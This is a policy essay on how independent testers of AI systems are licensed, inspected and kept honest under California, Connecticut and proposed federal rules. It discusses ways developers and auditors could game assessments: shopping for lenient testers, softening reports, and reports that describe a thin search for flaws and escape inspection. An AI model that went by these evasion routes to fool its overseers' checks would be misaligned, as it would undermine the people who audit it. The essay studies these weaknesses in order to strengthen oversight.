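California's law, as published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for independent verification organizations (IVOs). The criteria must cover at least expertise, methods for assessing risk, conflicts of interest and independence. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO over false statements, poor records, cybersecurity lapses or conflicts that impair its independence.

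A company might volunteer for an assessment because it could help in court. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under the agency's standards counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence. Connecticut also offers verified companies "evidentiary support" in civil cases, according to Kalkar and colleagues. This is a sensible reward for careful companies, but it gives any company that wants evidence for its defence an extra reason to look for a lenient tester.

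According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to publish standards for AI audits. The final law instead has the agency identify existing standards with the help of working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know how the models work, and each company may point out when another argues for standards that favor itself. But all the companies would benefit from criteria that make their own assessments easy to pass.

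AB 1405 bars unregistered people from selling audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. To register, an auditor must describe its services, list any certifications and the standards it uses, and give the basis for any claims that its methods are accurate. It doesn't have to pass an examination, and the state must announce that registration isn't an endorsement. The register is therefore more useful for making complaints than for finding a trustworthy auditor. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to fix or contest the problem.

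According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the law bars anyone from seeking or negotiating a job with a company while auditing it, which would have removed the METR evaluator from a covered audit of Anthropic. An audit firm also can't assign anyone who, in the previous twelve months, had material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from joining the company for a year after the audit, but the legislature dropped this, so they can start negotiating a job as soon as the audit ends. Licensed accountants follow their own profession's independence rules instead.

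Connecticut's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five organisations under a pilot programme, according to a summary by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). A policy institute must then evaluate the programme and make recommendations. Because the pilot is small, the state can learn if the approved testers are poor before many people rely on them.

### How an IVO could lose its licence

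Under the FRONTIER Act, an Under Secretary of Commerce would license IVOs, and applicants would have to show that they are independent of the whole AI industry. Read literally, this requirement might exclude any firm that depends on fees from AI companies, yet the bill has each developer hire its own IVO. The Commerce Department would have to resolve the contradiction in regulations, which are due within 180 days of the bill becoming law.

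Very large developers would need a report at least every six months, including on models that only their own staff use. The IVO would send it to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. If Marta's firm had reported this way, an official would have seen the word "severe" before the head of safety could replace it.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence of an IVO that submitted a misleading plan, lost its independence or used obsolete methods. An IVO would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and recommended a repair that the developer failed to make. These penalties give a tester a much stronger reason to report honestly. They also encourage it to list every conceivable weakness to protect itself, and the developer may then overlook a serious weakness among hundreds of warnings.

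An assessor would also struggle to apply the bill's definition of adequate safeguards, which requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A red team can measure how often a jailbreak works, but not the benefits of a model nobody has used yet. An IVO that wanted to please its client could assume the benefits were large.

The bill's yearly audit of merely large developers closely follows the Illinois law, but the bill is inconsistent about whether the Under Secretary may read the full report. One clause gives her the redacted report, while another requires a developer to send her a full copy of anything it publishes with redactions. Only the second clause would improve on the Illinois law.

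Kalkar and colleagues report that the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would have protected independent verification organisations (IVOs) from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. This immunity would let a small tester criticise a rich developer without fearing a ruinous lawsuit, but it would also protect a tester that had barely examined the developer's system.

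### The White House Accord

The federal government has moved faster by voluntary agreement. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September 2026, AI companies signed commitments with President Trump. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

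Under these dates, a company may have to choose its auditor a month before it knows which controls the auditor should check. A hiring deadline also doesn't make the auditor independent. Anthropic's business partner Accenture could start work by 31 December as easily as a firm with no ties to Anthropic, so the accord's value depends heavily on whether anybody can reject an unsuitable choice.

Kalkar and colleagues had already criticised the accord in November for endorsing self-regulation, which they think risks lowering the standing of IVOs. They object that companies can shop around for a tester. But the accord calls for auditors a year before Illinois does, and companies may learn which arrangements work before the law sets them.

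### Inspecting the testers' work

A licence shows at most that a tester was good enough when it applied. Somebody has to read its later reports to learn whether they are any good. In American accounting, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), created by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, does this kind of checking. It inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and closely reviews a selection of their finished audits.

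Kalkar and colleagues want the body that designates IVOs to do the same. The body would examine some assessments at random, some because a mistake would have grave consequences, and some because of credible complaints. It would accept each one, accept it with corrections, or find it materially deficient. A tester whose conclusions lacked support would have to redo the analysis or run more tests at its own expense, and would get no new assignments if it failed repeatedly.

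Suppose Marta's firm completes 20 assessments a year and has softened one of them. If inspectors read four at random, they have a 20% chance of picking the softened one, the level at which softening a report stopped being profitable in the earlier example. Reading five raises the chance to 25%. These figures assume that inspectors recognise a softened report when they read it, but a report of a thin search for flaws can look much like a report of a thorough one. AI testing is still a small field, so inspectors could perhaps read every important report rather than a sample.

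The designation body would never evaluate AI systems itself, because it would then have to judge its own work or that of its competitors. Kalkar and colleagues would also have it approve each tester only for particular kinds of work, so that a firm competent to assess AI tutors for schools couldn't use its status to sell cybersecurity tests. The body could be private, like ABET, the American nonprofit that accredits engineering degrees using published criteria, expert reviewers, regular reassessment and appeals.

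Sometimes a tester reaches a weak conclusion because the developer withheld evidence. Kalkar and colleagues would let an arbitration authority make binding decisions in disputes over access. They would also make "insufficient evidence" a valid result, so that a developer couldn't pass by refusing to hand over its records.

### Standards and proficiency tests

International standards could supply some of the inspectors' criteria. ISO/IEC 17025 covers the competence of testing laboratories, including whether their methods suit the purpose. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify a company's system for managing AI. A red team is more like a laboratory than an auditor who examines procedures, so ISO/IEC 17025 fits it better. The fit is still loose because a good red-teamer abandons a method that isn't working, while a laboratory usually follows a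 fixed one.

A proficiency test measures what testers can do rather than how well they document it. Forensic laboratories test their staff on samples for which the organiser already knows the answer. In an AI version, the organiser might plant ten weaknesses in a model and give several firms a week to look for them. ISO/IEC 17043 sets rules for organisations that run such tests, including rules on impartiality.

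If Marta's firm found seven of the ten weaknesses and a rival found four, the difference could easily be luck, because the 95% confidence intervals for samples this small overlap widely. A useful test would need many more weaknesses. Kalkar and colleagues suggest hiding some tests among ordinary assignments, since people work harder when they know someone is marking them.

They also propose a professional certificate for evaluators, with regular renewal. There are no criteria for it yet, and no institution to award it.

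### Certifying a test that doesn't work

A tester can be honest, careful and certified and still use an invalid method. For decades, American courts accepted testimony from dentists who matched bite marks to suspects' teeth. A professional board certified some of them, which made their evidence more persuasive. In 2016, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology concluded that the method lacked scientific validity.

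The California Chamber of Commerce raised a similar objection to AB 1405. According to Citizen Portal, its representative called the bill "premature" because the field has no objective standards for judging auditors, and warned that a register without them would "breed distrust". The Chamber represents companies that might have to pay for audits, so it has a reason to prefer delay. But Kalkar and colleagues, who favour IVOs, agree that the standards and institutions are missing.

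One proposal is to approve testers in stages. At first, the body that designates testers would check only what it can verify, such as expertise and record-keeping. Separate research bodies would find out which tests measure what they are meant to, as American drug regulators expect companies to show for laboratory procedures. Testers would later have to use the proven methods. Until then, they would have to disclose when no reliable method exists for answering a client's question.

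The FRONTIER Act would make this kind of caution difficult. The Under Secretary may license an IVO only after finding every part of its plan adequate to ensure acceptable safety, but developers don't need an assessment until a year after she licenses the first IVO able to take a client. If she applies the standard strictly, she may license nobody and the assessment requirement would never take effect, but relaxing it to get the system started would mean certifying methods she can't yet know to be adequate. Congress could avoid this dilemma by allowing provisional licences that specify which questions the holder can answer.

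Brundage and colleagues propose a similar label for audits. Their scale has four levels of assurance, which rise as the auditor has to take less on trust from the company. They place the best current practice at level 1, want the leading developers to reach level 2 soon, and say that levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. A reader who sees "level 1" on a clean report should therefore know that the report doesn't prove the model is safe. The label would help less if an advertisement left out the level and just called the model "independently audited".

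### Should governments do the testing?

A government could employ the testers itself. Public testers don't depend on developers for contracts, and they may know secret facts about weapons that a private firm could never obtain. But their salaries are often too low to attract people whom AI companies also want to hire, and a new administration can cut their budget or change their priorities. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors, partly because they don't want to rely entirely on governments for technical skill, capacity and speed. Under their proposal, a nonprofit would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. The government would have final approval over the nonprofit's standards.

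Governments have conflicts of interest too. The US Commerce Department promotes American business, and under the FRONTIER Act one of its officials would license the people who assess American AI companies. That official might fear that strict testers would help foreign competitors. The department's bias need not always favour developers, as its order against Claude Fable 5 showed. Still, the licensing office would be better placed in an agency with no duty to promote the industry.

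A government that buys AI also has mixed motives. It wants to know about flaws before it depends on a model, but the officials who chose the model may prefer not to hear that they chose badly. Brundage and colleagues propose writing audit requirements into public contracts, which would use the government's buying power to increase testing. The purchasing office shouldn't then pick the auditor or decide whether a bad report matters.

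Separating the buyer from the tester can work inside a government, but the tester also needs access to the supplier. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's Auditor General examined a computer system at the state's unemployment agency. The Auditor General was independent of the agency, but the agency depended on a company, FAST Enterprises, for its data and failed to provide credible, complete and timely records. Kalkar and colleagues conclude that the law should require a developer to give testers the information it holds, even when the organisation under test is the developer's customer.
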